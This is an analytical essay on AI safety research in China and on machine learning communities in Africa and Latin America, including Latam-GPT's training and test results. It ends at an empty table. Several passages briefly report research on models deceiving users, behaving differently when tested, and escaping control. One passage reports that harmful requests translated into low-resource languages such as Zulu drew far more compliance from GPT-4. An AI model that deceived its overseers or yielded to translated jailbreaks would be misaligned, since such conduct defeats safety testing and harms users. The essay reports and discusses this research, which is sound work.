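Singer and colleagues argue that events in 2023 made AI safety a respectable policy topic in China, though one that still ranked below economic growth. Senior Chinese figures signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. In November, a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics to the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, and China signed the summit's declaration. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* recalls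 that some people had fiercely opposed China's presence at the summit.

Concordia AI published its first list of Chinese safety groups, with 13 names, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The next edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), was stricter. It listed a group only if one of its members had been among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers about frontier models in roughly a year. Five groups dropped out, two merged and four joined, which left 11. Because the test was stricter, the shorter list doesn't mean that interest had fallen.

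Most of the 11 groups were at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. Two others are hard to classify as Chinese, because Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company and the ByteDance team on the list had done its safety research in the United States. Eight of the groups had a leading researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or whose citations were in the top 2 per cent of their field. These records are evidence that established scientists had taken up AI safety, whereas programmes such as MATS in Berkeley mostly bring in newcomers. They are weaker evidence that the groups' safety work will be good, though Concordia AI treats them as a sign of that.

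The July 2026 edition lists 28 groups, up from 11. Twenty are at universities, partly because China has hardly any independent nonprofits like those that started the field in California. If a group still needs three papers to be listed, the increase overstates how many laboratories are new to the subject. Chinese researchers now write four or five times as many of these papers a year as in 2023–24, so a laboratory that used to write one a year could easily reach three without changing direction.

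Alignment was the most common subject in 2024. Groups studied how to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, whether values taught in one language carry over to others, and how several AI agents could follow shared social norms. Others worked on watermarks for machine-written text and on the misuse of AI in chemistry. A test from Shanghai AI Laboratory checked models for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony.

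More recent papers cover topics that would be familiar to researchers in Berkeley or London. Chinese researchers have studied whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, how models deceive users, and what happens inside a model that behaves well on the surface. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes how a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The laboratory found early, measurable signs of the abilities that could lead to a loss of control. Labenz matched nearly every Chinese paper he mentioned with a Western one, apart from two on attacks against robots, which he thought had a more Chinese flavour. But he had picked the papers to show the similarity, and he admitted he had not studied some of them. Concordia AI's full collection,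 which anyone can search online, would be a fairer basis for the comparison.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about a tenth of the papers that Concordia AI collects. It is a government-backed research centre that mainly aims to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, points out that safety is not the laboratory's stated focus. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, and built SALAD-Bench, a safety test with more than 200 questions on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and psychological manipulation.

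Its director, Zhou Bowen, gave Chinese AI safety its best-known slogan in a 2024 speech at WAIC, the Shanghai conference, when he said that safety should rise in step with capability. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, a developer that follows this principle moves up a 45-degree line. A developer below the line has made its models more capable without making them correspondingly safer.

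The principle is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit. Doubling every safety score would lift some models from below the line to above it without making anyone safer. The principle can be tested only once someone fixes the two scales. Concordia AI has done this for 47 models, with scores covering cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. In Labenz's reading, the closed models, mostly American, are on or slightly above the line, while the open-weight models, mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it. He had not looked into what the scores mean in practice. Readers also cannot use the graph to separate the effect of a developer's country from the effect of releasing the weights, because the two overlap so much.

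Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety organisation that tries to break models' safeguards, ranks the developers in a similar order, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese ones easier still. Some of the gap may depend on what is tested, because Chinese companies often add a separate filter that cuts off a forbidden answer halfway through. A model tested without that filter will look less safe than the app people in China use. Concordia AI tests through the companies' own online services where it can, which should catch some of these filters. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

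Labenz inferred from the 45-degree line that there is little point in making safety measures much stronger than today's capabilities require. Many safety researchers in Berkeley and London would object that the methods for controlling a very capable system need to exist before the system does, because there may be no time to develop them afterwards.

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which describes how a developer should monitor and manage the risks of its most advanced models. The laboratory then used the framework to assess a range of Chinese and foreign models. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers, Singer, Elmgren and Guest call this a significant step. Chinese evaluators had until then paid little attention to strategic deception, to AI systems that do research on their own, or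 to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks tested and the methods used had become closer to those in American and British evaluations, and the laboratory used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

The framework does not bind the companies that make China's best-known models. Concordia AI helped write it, so Concordia is not an independent judge of how well the framework works.

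### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, a group of leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The last word of its Chinese name means "network", which describes it better than "association". Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

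| CnAISDA leader | Position |
|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs; the association's main spokesperson |
| Andrew Yao | China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science |
| Xue Lan | Adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Wei Kai | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry |
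| Xu Wei | Computer science institute at Tsinghua University |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences |

These are influential people, but the association has very little authority. Its main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes and experts, and it neither regulates developers nor tests their models. According to AI Frontiers, in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or website in Chinese. By comparison, McAleese counts 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, though its exact legal relationship with the state is unclear.

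Singer and colleagues think the loose structure suited the government because it did not have to choose one institution over its rivals. They were surprised that the China Center for Information Industry Development was a member, since it has little connection with AI safety. It coordinates more than 20 industry organisations, so it may be there to provide administrative help, or to represent the "development" in the association's name.

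CnAISDA hosted the first main session on AI safety at WAIC in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Singer and colleagues expected the association's real effect to come through the added prestige of its members, and there is now some evidence for that. On 20 March 2026 TC260, the committee that writes China's main AI safety standards, set up a separate working group on AI safety. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen chairs the group and Wei Kai is one of its four vice-chairs. The other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the country's information security testing centre. Zhou and Wei, both leaders of CnAISDA, therefore help to write national standards, though they may well have got these positions without the association.

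The new group's first priorities were practical ones, such as the safety of AI agents, guardrails, and services in which a chatbot plays a human character. But at its first meeting, Zhou also called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. A month earlier, Wei Kai's institution, CAICT, had also added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety tests. In 2025, CAICT had published test results only on made-up answers and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list.

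Other evidence suggests that frontier safety ranks fairly low. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in 2025 that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but rated this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that the Chinese field was still far less mature than the American one. Their assessment predates the standards group and the Tsinghua hub. But after WAIC in July 2026, one expert in DigiChina's *Forum* was still waiting to see whether signals from top leaders would lead to more technical safety research or tighter rules for companies.

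### The safety hub at Tsinghua

A few days before that conference, Tsinghua's College of AI opened a safety hub, modelled on the shared offices where researchers meet in Berkeley and London. Almost everything known about it in English comes from Labenz, who attended the launch. The only written source he could find was Tsinghua's announcement in Chinese.

Speakers said they wanted to match Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI. They had counted about 16 such hubs around the world. The Tsinghua hub plans to host researchers from abroad and pay for its students to spend time at other hubs. One of its five founding board members is a European professor who is moving to Beijing to help run it. Researchers who presented their work that day credited Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and two American testing organisations, METR and Palisade Research.

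Organisers told Labenz that the money came from neither the government nor the university. He assumed it was philanthropic but did not fully understand the arrangement. If he is right, the hub is an exception in China, where private donors rarely support speculative research.

The speeches and slides are good evidence that the organisers follow Western safety research closely and want to join its network, but they can't show whether the hub will work. It may take several years to find out whether foreign researchers want to spend months in Beijing and can get permission to do so.

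### How researchers describe themselves

Labenz found that most AI safety researchers in China are conventional academics who took a doctorate, a postdoctoral post and then a professorship. Few resemble the outsiders who began the American field on internet forums. He asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their "p(doom)" over lunch, meaning their estimates of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe. The professor said no, and wondered whether Americans really did that. The colleagues also did not read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of very rapid AI progress, because its account of rivalry between the two countries made it "too political".

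The researchers themselves gave a more practical reason for their work. AI systems used to answer questions and now take actions, so somebody has to make sure those actions are safe. Labenz heard this nearly everywhere he went. He also noticed more interest in reliability and child protection than in America. Most researchers wanted AI to follow clear rules dependably, and few had thought about giving it a good character. When he asked whether anyone was trying to base an AI's values on Confucian thought, one professor said theirs was probably the generation of Chinese people that knew least about traditional philosophy, because they were all engineers.

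Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, had given a similar description in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview from October 2025. He said the Chinese AI community thinks less about when human-level AI will arrive and more about useful applications. Their agreement is some evidence that the description is accurate, but Labenz conducted that interview and relied on Concordia AI's reports for his own account, so his impressions are not independent of Tse's.

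Labenz also depended on live translation at some events and found the translated panel discussions very hard to follow. Organisers kept him out of some closed-door talks because he hosts a podcast. He chose not to name the people he met or say where they worked, so readers can't check his account with them or tell how many people his stories come from.

The people Labenz met were also the ones most likely to welcome an American visitor. He heard that some in China regard AI safety as a Western plot to slow the country down, but he met nobody who seemed to believe it. People who did would have had little reason to invite him. This selection bias is a bigger problem for his account than his funding. He paid for his own flights and hotels and accepted about six meals. Anthropic sponsored the episode, in which he ranked Anthropic and OpenAI above every other company for safety, but Concordia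 AI and Gleave had arrived at much the same ranking, and Anthropic has no obvious interest in how he describes Chinese professors' views.

Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, described a very different mood in a personal blog post in September 2026, partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu writes the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips, and expects AI to do it equally well within a year. Liu wrote that refusing to help would change nothing, because other companies would build the same systems anyway. Liu wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make that happen. Many American safety researchers consider the open release of the most capable models one of the main dangers.

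Liu's post suggests that the professors may have a hard time persuading some of the engineers who build the models. Liu is named, unlike the people Labenz spoke with, and wrote the post for Chinese readers. But Liu is not a safety researcher, and one viral post can't show what DeepSeek's staff think.

### What companies have promised and published

Chinese companies have made several rounds of safety promises. Some joined the commitments that AI developers from around the world made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which included publishing a plan for handling severe risks. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a similar set of Chinese commitments through an industry alliance led by CAICT. Companies renewed and slightly extended these at WAIC in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name, but without DeepSeek. In February 2026, 13 companies signed commitments on AI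 agents.

By October 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed in Seoul had kept its promises, according to AI Frontiers, though companies elsewhere also had a patchy record. The Chinese companies had still not published their plans for severe risks when Labenz visited in July 2026. He guessed that both companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping.

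The government gives companies plenty of safety work. Anyone who wants to launch an AI product for the Chinese public must get on an official list, which now includes more than 6,000 companies. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the vendors who help with the paperwork and the firms that sell testing. The people who do this work are missing from lists of research groups, and much of their work has little to do with frontier risks.

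SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm, checked how often Chinese developers publish safety test results. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published results to 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those had results available by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

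Concordia AI's finding sounds much better. Five of the ten major Chinese companies it examined had recently published a safety evaluation along with a model. Both findings can be right, because a company that has done this once counts among the five even if it released dozens of other models without safety results. The 857 releases also go back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. Counting American releases the same way would make the figure easier to interpret. Labenz thought that without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies would be only slightly ahead of the Chinese ones.

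He thought big, established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent took safety more seriously than start-ups did. Senior managers at one large company insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks and said they had an AI agent send them a daily summary of the American safety debate. He thought start-ups were more inclined to reason that their models were only catching up with American ones that had been public for months without a disaster.

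In the autumn of 2026, start-ups took safety measures too. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing the weights in stages. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Among the larger companies, Alibaba added guardrails to its new flagship and kept a more powerful version closed, which may also be good for business. Tencent went furthest, publishing an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests of frontier risks. Thorbecke believes no other major Chinese AI company had done this before.

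Even if all five models came with published results and were new to SemiAnalysis's count of 857, they would raise the share only from 3.6 to about 4.2 per cent. A better measure from now on would be how many leading companies publish test results for their strongest model on the day they release it.

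## Machine learning communities in Africa and Latin America

Researchers in Africa and Latin America have built sizeable machine learning communities since 2017, but most of their work never reaches the large conferences and so does not appear in the usual counts. The Economist counted only two first authors at NeurIPS 2025 who worked in Africa and nine who worked in Latin America. Less than four months before that conference, 988 people met in Kigali for a week of machine learning classes and talks, and some of them presented 277 research posters.

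### The Deep Learning Indaba

The Deep Learning Indaba is an annual African meeting, part summer school and part conference. "Indaba" is a Zulu and Xhosa word for a gathering to discuss something important. According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Learning Indaba*, just over 300 people from 23 African countries came to the first meeting, in Johannesburg in 2017, and 650 people came to the second, in Stellenbosch a year later.

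Deep Learning Indaba's meeting grew from about 600 people in Senegal in 2024 to 988 in Rwanda in 2025. Its *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026) gives 2,974 applicants and 390 travel grants (up from 200), so about two in five attendees had help with travel if everyone with a grant came. Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda sent the most people. Some of the report's other figures vary from page to page, including the number of African countries (43 or 47) and the share of attendees who were women (40 or 44 per cent, down from half in 2024). The August 2026 meeting was in Lagos, and its theme was "Sovereign Intelligence".

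Local teams also run smaller national meetings under the name IndabaX. In 2025 they held 44, with about 6,000 participants in total. The average grant was about $2,000 per event, or less than $15 per participant. Universities and local sponsors presumably covered the rest, and volunteers did much of the work.

Deep Learning Indaba lists 38 major donors and partners, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome, the British foreign ministry, African companies and Rwandan government bodies. Every donor pays less than 15 per cent of the annual budget. The organisers therefore depend much less on any one funder than AI safety researchers do on Coefficient Giving, although much of the money comes from North America and Britain.

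The 2025 meeting was the first to publish full peer-reviewed proceedings. Reviewers accepted 19 of about 95 papers, a slightly lower rate than at NeurIPS. Experienced researchers trained some of the 87 reviewers, and a mentoring scheme paired each of 20 authors with someone who could help them prepare a manuscript.

Many of the 19 papers are about African languages, including translation, speech recognition and speech synthesis. In one of them, Hussen and colleagues examined 20 language models and found that together they supported 42 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages, with four languages dominating. Other work at the meeting dealt with health, farming, climate and conservation:

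- One team is building a phone app that compares a medicine's packaging with known examples to detect counterfeits.
- Another helps midwives screen for cervical cancer where there are few specialists.
- A project on wildlife cameras tackles a problem with small datasets. Models that identify most animals correctly often miss leopards and pangolins, which are rare or active at night, so the researchers make the model pass doubtful pictures to an expert.
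- Three South African women designed a sign language translator that needs neither expensive equipment nor an internet connection.

The Deep Learning Indaba's 2026 programme includes a poster on using ground measurements of rain to warn of floods. Several lasting research groups began as Indaba workshops, including AfriClimate AI, the health group SisonkeBiotik and the language group Masakhane.

### How Masakhane builds a translator

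Jade Abbott, a machine learning engineer, started Masakhane during the 2019 Indaba in Kenya, according to Stellenbosch University. The name means roughly "we build together" in Zulu.

A translation system learns from parallel text, meaning sentences in one language matched with their translations in another. English and French have enormous amounts of it, while most African languages have very little. Nekoto, Osei and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, argue that machine translation specialists cannot fix this alone, because they usually don't speak the languages and can't judge the results. Masakhane's method brings in the people who can:

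1. Members work out who a translation system depends on. Their list has people who write texts, people who translate them, curators who choose what to include, technologists who build the models, and evaluators who judge the output.
2. Volunteers join online and take on one or more of these roles. They do not need a degree in the subject.
3. Someone who wants to build a model picks a language, often their own, and collects parallel text. Much of the early text came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses' publications in more than 300 languages.
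4. The volunteer runs a shared program that trains a translation model on free online hardware. Most of the code stays the same from one language to the next.
5. Software compares the model's output with human translations that it did not see in training. For some languages, speakers also check the output themselves.
6. The volunteer publishes the data, the code and the score, which gives the next person something to improve on.

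By 2020 the group had published benchmarks for over 30 languages. Each benchmark consisted of a public test set and a first score, so having one didn't mean that the translations were good. Speakers had evaluated the output for only about a third of the languages. For the others, an automatic score on religious text is weak evidence of how well a model would translate a conversation at a clinic.

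The participatory method also succeeded because people without formal training made contributions that specialists could not have made. The paper had dozens of authors and was one of the two winners of the Wikimedia Foundation's first research award. Masakhane has since moved well beyond translation. Ars Electronica's *Masakhane* lists grants from Google for question answering in 10 African languages, and from the Lacuna Fund for datasets for tasks such as analyzing sentiment and recognizing names.

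### KHIPU and Chile's national centre

Latin American researchers have held a similar meeting, KHIPU, since 2019, usually every two years. KHIPU says it has trained more than 1,200 people over four meetings and awarded more than 520 travel and accommodation grants over three meetings. That is about 170 grants per meeting, less than half the number the Indaba gave in 2025. Selected participants pay no registration fee.

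More than 800 people took part in KHIPU's March 2025 meeting in Santiago, according to Inria Chile's *The role of Inria and academia-industry collaboration in artificial intelligence* (2025). KHIPU reports "500+" selected attendees per meeting. The larger number may include speakers, sponsors and people who came on the last day, which KHIPU held at a different venue for the wider Chilean AI community. The next meeting will be in São Paulo in April 2027.

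The research often relates to public services. KHIPU's *Poster Sessions 2025* includes a plan for teaching AI in Argentine schools, from early childhood through high school. At another regional meeting in 2026, a team from the Buenos Aires city health ministry presented a way to remove patients' identities from electronic health records so that researchers can use the records. *SALA 2026* (2026), a participant's account of that meeting, also describes a panel on whether Latin America needs its own foundation models.

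Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) grew out of the country's 2021 AI policy, according to RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The centre carries out research, helps companies adopt AI, and works with the UN's regional economic commission to publish an annual index of AI in 19 countries.

*Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports that Brazil and Mexico have 68 per cent of the region's active AI researchers. But Brazil and Chile have 82 per cent of the region's authors in the main programmes of the top conferences, and only seven of the 19 countries have any such authors. Many of Mexico's AI researchers evidently publish in other venues.

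### Latam-GPT, step by step

CENIA began work on Latam-GPT, an open language model for Latin America and the Caribbean, in October 2023. Álvaro Soto, the centre's director, wanted a model that represented the region's history, food, customs and ways of speaking better than models trained mostly on English text.

CENIA's staff first had to find text that other developers did not have. They asked universities, libraries, ministries and foundations for it, starting with people they already knew. According to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, they obtained court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. Soto and colleagues report that the partners provided over 900 gigabytes, or about 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That is roughly 1.3 million books of 300 pages.

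Next, the team removed duplicates, offensive passages and personal details, and sorted the documents by country and subject. Lawyers at Datysoc, a research group in Uruguay, advised on copyright, which is a problem because most Latin American countries have few copyright exceptions that would cover this use.

CENIA started with Llama 3.1, an American model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained it further. Featherless AI's *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026) reports that this stage used about 297 billion tokens covering 20 countries. Finally, the team trained the model on examples of instructions and good answers so that it would work as an assistant.

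Cost explains much of the decision to adapt an existing model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token. Florez (2026), in *LatamGPT*, who leads this part of the project, applies it to both options:

- From scratch, with 2 trillion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations, or 39 days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips.
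- Starting from Llama, with 300 billion tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion = 1.26 × 10²³ operations, or 6 days on the same chips.

The times are optimistic because they imply nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on each chip. That is about the H200's theoretical maximum at low precision, and real training runs usually achieve less than half of it. Whatever the chips' speed, adapting Llama took an estimated 15 per cent of the computing that a new model would have needed.

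Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) reports that Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, presented Latam-GPT in February 2026. By then more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists had taken part, according to bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026). CENIA released the weights on 1 June without any test results, so Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests in Spanish for *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (2026). The first two tests in this table are about Latin American culture, and the other two measure general reasoning and school mathematics.

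| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (104,847 questions) | 39.5% | 37.6% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Trueque (500 questions) | 54.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| MMLU-ProX, reasoning | 45.8% | 61.5% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| MGSM, mathematics | 78.8% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 86.8% |

Training on all that regional text put Latam-GPT about two percentage points ahead of Meta's own version of Llama on CHOCLO. The test has so many questions that the gain is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and CHOCLO comes from the Latam-GPT project itself. If its questions draw on the same kinds of documents as the training text, the test favours Latam-GPT. Google's much smaller Gemma 4 won easily on Trueque, a test that people reviewed by hand. Latam-GPT also scored higher than Llama on Trueque, but that lead could be chance because the test has only 500 questions.

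The losses are larger. Latam-GPT scored almost 16 points below Meta's version of Llama on reasoning. Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new ones, but he can't confirm it because CENIA has not released the intermediate version from between the two training stages. Araujo has published with Soto before, so he is not a complete outsider, but if anything that makes the unflattering results more credible.

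Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* raises the more basic objection that large American companies could adapt their own models to the region at little cost. It puts the project's initial funding at about $550,000. Soto and colleagues give a later figure of close to $3 million, which is still tiny compared with the budgets of the leading laboratories.

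The project's supporters often talk about digital sovereignty, but the first version achieves it only partly. The base model is Meta's, the chips are Nvidia's, and Amazon provided the servers, some of them in the United States. The University of Tarapacá in northern Chile is setting up a computing centre for later versions. Araujo thinks the text collection and the tests may stay useful longer than the model, since developers could use them to improve any future system. That seems right, and it would make Gemma's win on Trueque less of a threat to the project.

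### Computing, money and emigration

Brazil has more than 121,000 teraflops (trillion operations per second) of high-performance computing, compared with 8,582 in Argentina and 7,235 in Mexico. Soto and colleagues say that Brazil has over 90 per cent of the region's total, but its share is at most about 88 per cent by these three figures. More than half of the 19 countries have no high-performance computing at all. Running Latam-GPT at full precision takes about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly the amount in six good gaming cards. Many of the universities it is meant for will therefore need a compressed version or a cloud account.

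Latin America and the Caribbean produce 6.6 per cent of the world's economic output but receive 1.12 per cent of global AI investment. The number of countries with doctoral programmes in AI rose from four to eight in a year, which leaves 11 of the 19 countries counted without one. Students in those 11 countries who want a doctorate in AI have to go abroad or study it within another department.

Many people with these skills leave. LinkedIn profiles show that nearly every Latin American country loses more people with AI skills than it gains, with especially heavy losses in Argentina and Venezuela. Departures rose sharply in 2022, as employers worldwide began hiring more of these people. The data may exaggerate the loss, because people who want to work abroad have more reason to keep their profiles up to date. Soto and colleagues blame a lack of good jobs at home, though the director of CENIA's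 index could be expected to stress a shortage of investment. Some emigrants do contribute to the region later, such as Omar Florez, who spent over a decade in Silicon Valley before he led Latam-GPT's training.

In Africa, the Indaba's application figures suggest that many more people want to attend than it has room for. The Kigali meeting had 988 attendees, about a third of the number who applied. Those 988 included speakers and sponsors who hadn't applied, so more than two out of three applicants missed out.

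### When the large conferences come south

The large conferences have started to meet in these regions. ICLR was held in Kigali in 2023, the first time one of the three main machine learning conferences had met in Africa. FAccT was in Rio de Janeiro in 2024, NeurIPS opened a second site in Mexico City in 2025, and ICLR met in Rio in 2026.

A conference's location can have a large effect on who attends. When ICLR met in Rio, more people took part from Brazil than from Canada. If Brazil's share of ICLR papers is similar to Latin America's share at NeurIPS, very few of the Brazilian participants were lead authors. Most would have come to listen, meet people, present at workshops or help run the event, which can matter a great deal to a student who has never met the researchers whose papers they read.

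There is much less sign of an effect on authorship. Both regions still had only a handful of first authors at NeurIPS 2025, despite the Mexican site and the earlier ICLR in Kigali. This is unsurprising because reviewers don't consider where a conference will be held. A master's student inspired by the Kigali meeting to start a doctorate would probably not have finished it yet. A fairer test would compare Rwandan and Brazilian authorship over the five years before and after each meeting, with neighbouring countries as a control.

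A local site can also change a conference's programme. In 2025 NeurIPS held a workshop on AI research in Mexico. *Research Development of AI in Mexico* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that scientists there have worked on robotics, language processing and related subjects for four decades and are now turning towards applications. The organisers wanted to connect and publicise Mexican research, which a workshop can do even before more Mexican papers are accepted at the main conference.

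The Indaba suggests that travel money can partly substitute for a nearby venue. Rwanda hosted the Kigali meeting but was not among the three countries with the most attendees. This is weak evidence, because Rwanda is much smaller than Nigeria, Kenya or Uganda, but most of the Nigerians could hardly have come without help. Organisers can also fly 390 people to a meeting every year, whereas ICLR may not return to Kigali for a decade or more.

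### AI safety groups and the argument about priorities

A few groups in both regions work specifically on AI safety. ILINA, in Nairobi, trains African researchers and studies AI governance and catastrophic risks. AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, runs courses and supports people who want to enter the field. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub formed around students at the city's main university, and the Condor Initiative introduces Brazilian students to the subject.

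The AI safety groups in Africa and Latin America are small next to the organisations in California and London. McAleese's 2025 headcount includes no technical organisation with a clear main office in either region, though some remote staff may live there. Groups that want money from AI safety funders have to convince the same few grant-makers as everyone else in the field, while the Deep Learning Indaba can approach health charities, development agencies and technology companies.

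Links with the regional AI community do exist. The people Soto and colleagues thank for help with their index include Carlos Gutiérrez of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and Guillem Bas of ORCG, a Spanish-speaking think tank on global catastrophic risks.

One view is that frontier risk is a distraction for these regions. Skilled researchers are scarce, and one who spends five years studying how future models might deceive their human supervisors is not working on cancer screening or on speech recognition for a language with no usable software. Foreign funders can also pull people towards foreign priorities. The main regional bodies have mostly put other concerns ahead of frontier risk. The Montevideo Declaration, which KHIPU's participants presented in 2023 with the backing of more than 100 specialists, calls for AI that serves the public good, respects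 human rights and meets Latin America's own needs. Deep Learning Indaba introduced its 2026 theme by remarking that "the world races toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level abilities in all areas), then turned to Africa's ability to build and understand its own systems.

The opposing view is that people in Africa and Latin America cannot opt out of AI's risks. A pandemic designed with AI's help would cross borders, and countries with weaker hospitals would probably suffer more. Companies in California and Hangzhou decide when a system is safe enough to release. African and Latin American governments have little influence over them, although Vukosi Marivate, one of the Indaba's founders, now sits on a UN scientific panel on AI. On this view, a region that leaves AI safety to others will have no experts of its own when it needs them.

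Much of the disagreement is about whether the two kinds of work compete, and in language research they often don't. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu, Guarani and other languages with little training data, and found that GPT-4 complied far more often than it did in English. Newer models may do better, but checking them requires test sets and fluent speakers, which Masakhane's volunteers have learned to organise. Soto and colleagues, whose index is mainly about getting more people to use AI, also call for rigorous tests of safety and of alignment with human objectives.

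The competition for people is also small at present. If ten of the 988 people in Kigali had gone to work on frontier safety, the Indaba community would have lost about 1 per cent of its members. The distraction argument would be much stronger against a plan to move a large part of the regions' research money into that work.

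## Language, recruitment, money and travel as explanations

Researchers in China write more NeurIPS papers than those in any other country, yet few of them work for AI safety organisations, and few seem to publish on AI ethics. Perhaps more would join these fields if they could follow the English debate, hear about the jobs, find funding or get a visa. These obstacles are real, but machine learning researchers also write in English, need salaries and fly to conferences, so an obstacle explains the gap only if it is a bigger problem in safety or ethics than in machine learning. Recruitment and money are bigger problems for jobs at safety organisations, but they explain much less about who writes safety papers.

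### Long essays in English

Language could well matter more in AI safety and AI ethics than in machine learning. A researcher with modest English can read and write machine learning papers because they are fairly short, follow a standard plan and present much of their content in equations, tables and code. Early AI safety writing was harder to follow because much of it took the form of long forum posts with their own vocabulary, and some of the best objections were in the comments. AI ethics draws on law, philosophy and social science, where most of the argument is in the prose.

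*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post from April 2023, gives some support to this idea. It describes the people on China's AI safety and effective altruism forums as mostly expatriates and people outside the country, who wrote mainly in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. This is one person's impression, and most of the growth in Chinese safety research came later. Volunteers were still working on translation in 2026. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) welcomes several recent projects, including Babel Translation and the Thoughts Memo account on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

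The scientists who started the Chinese field read English work without waiting for translations. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen were already drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2021. More recent papers follow the English literature closely. The opening paragraph of a 2025 paper with Zhou Bowen as last author (linked in the show notes for Labenz's episode of *Cognitive Revolution*) cites a Western research agenda on guaranteeing that AI systems are safe. Now that AI translation is so cheap, the language barrier may be higher for English speakers trying to follow Chinese work. *China x AI Reference List* (2025), a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that most of its readers can't easily read Chinese.

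Someone who reads English papers every day may still do badly in a fellowship interview or struggle to follow a fast argument over lunch in Berkeley. Machine learning researchers can build a career without such interviews or conversations, because reviewers judge a written paper. If language still keeps people out of AI safety, the barrier is probably spoken English.

### India, Germany, Japan and Singapore

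If English were the main barrier, India and Singapore should do well in AI safety, and Germany and Japan should do badly. The table combines ETO's article counts for 2019 to 2024 with McAleese's 2025 headcount of technical staff, grouped by main office.

| Country | Safety articles | Articles in the most-cited tenth | Technical staff at listed organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
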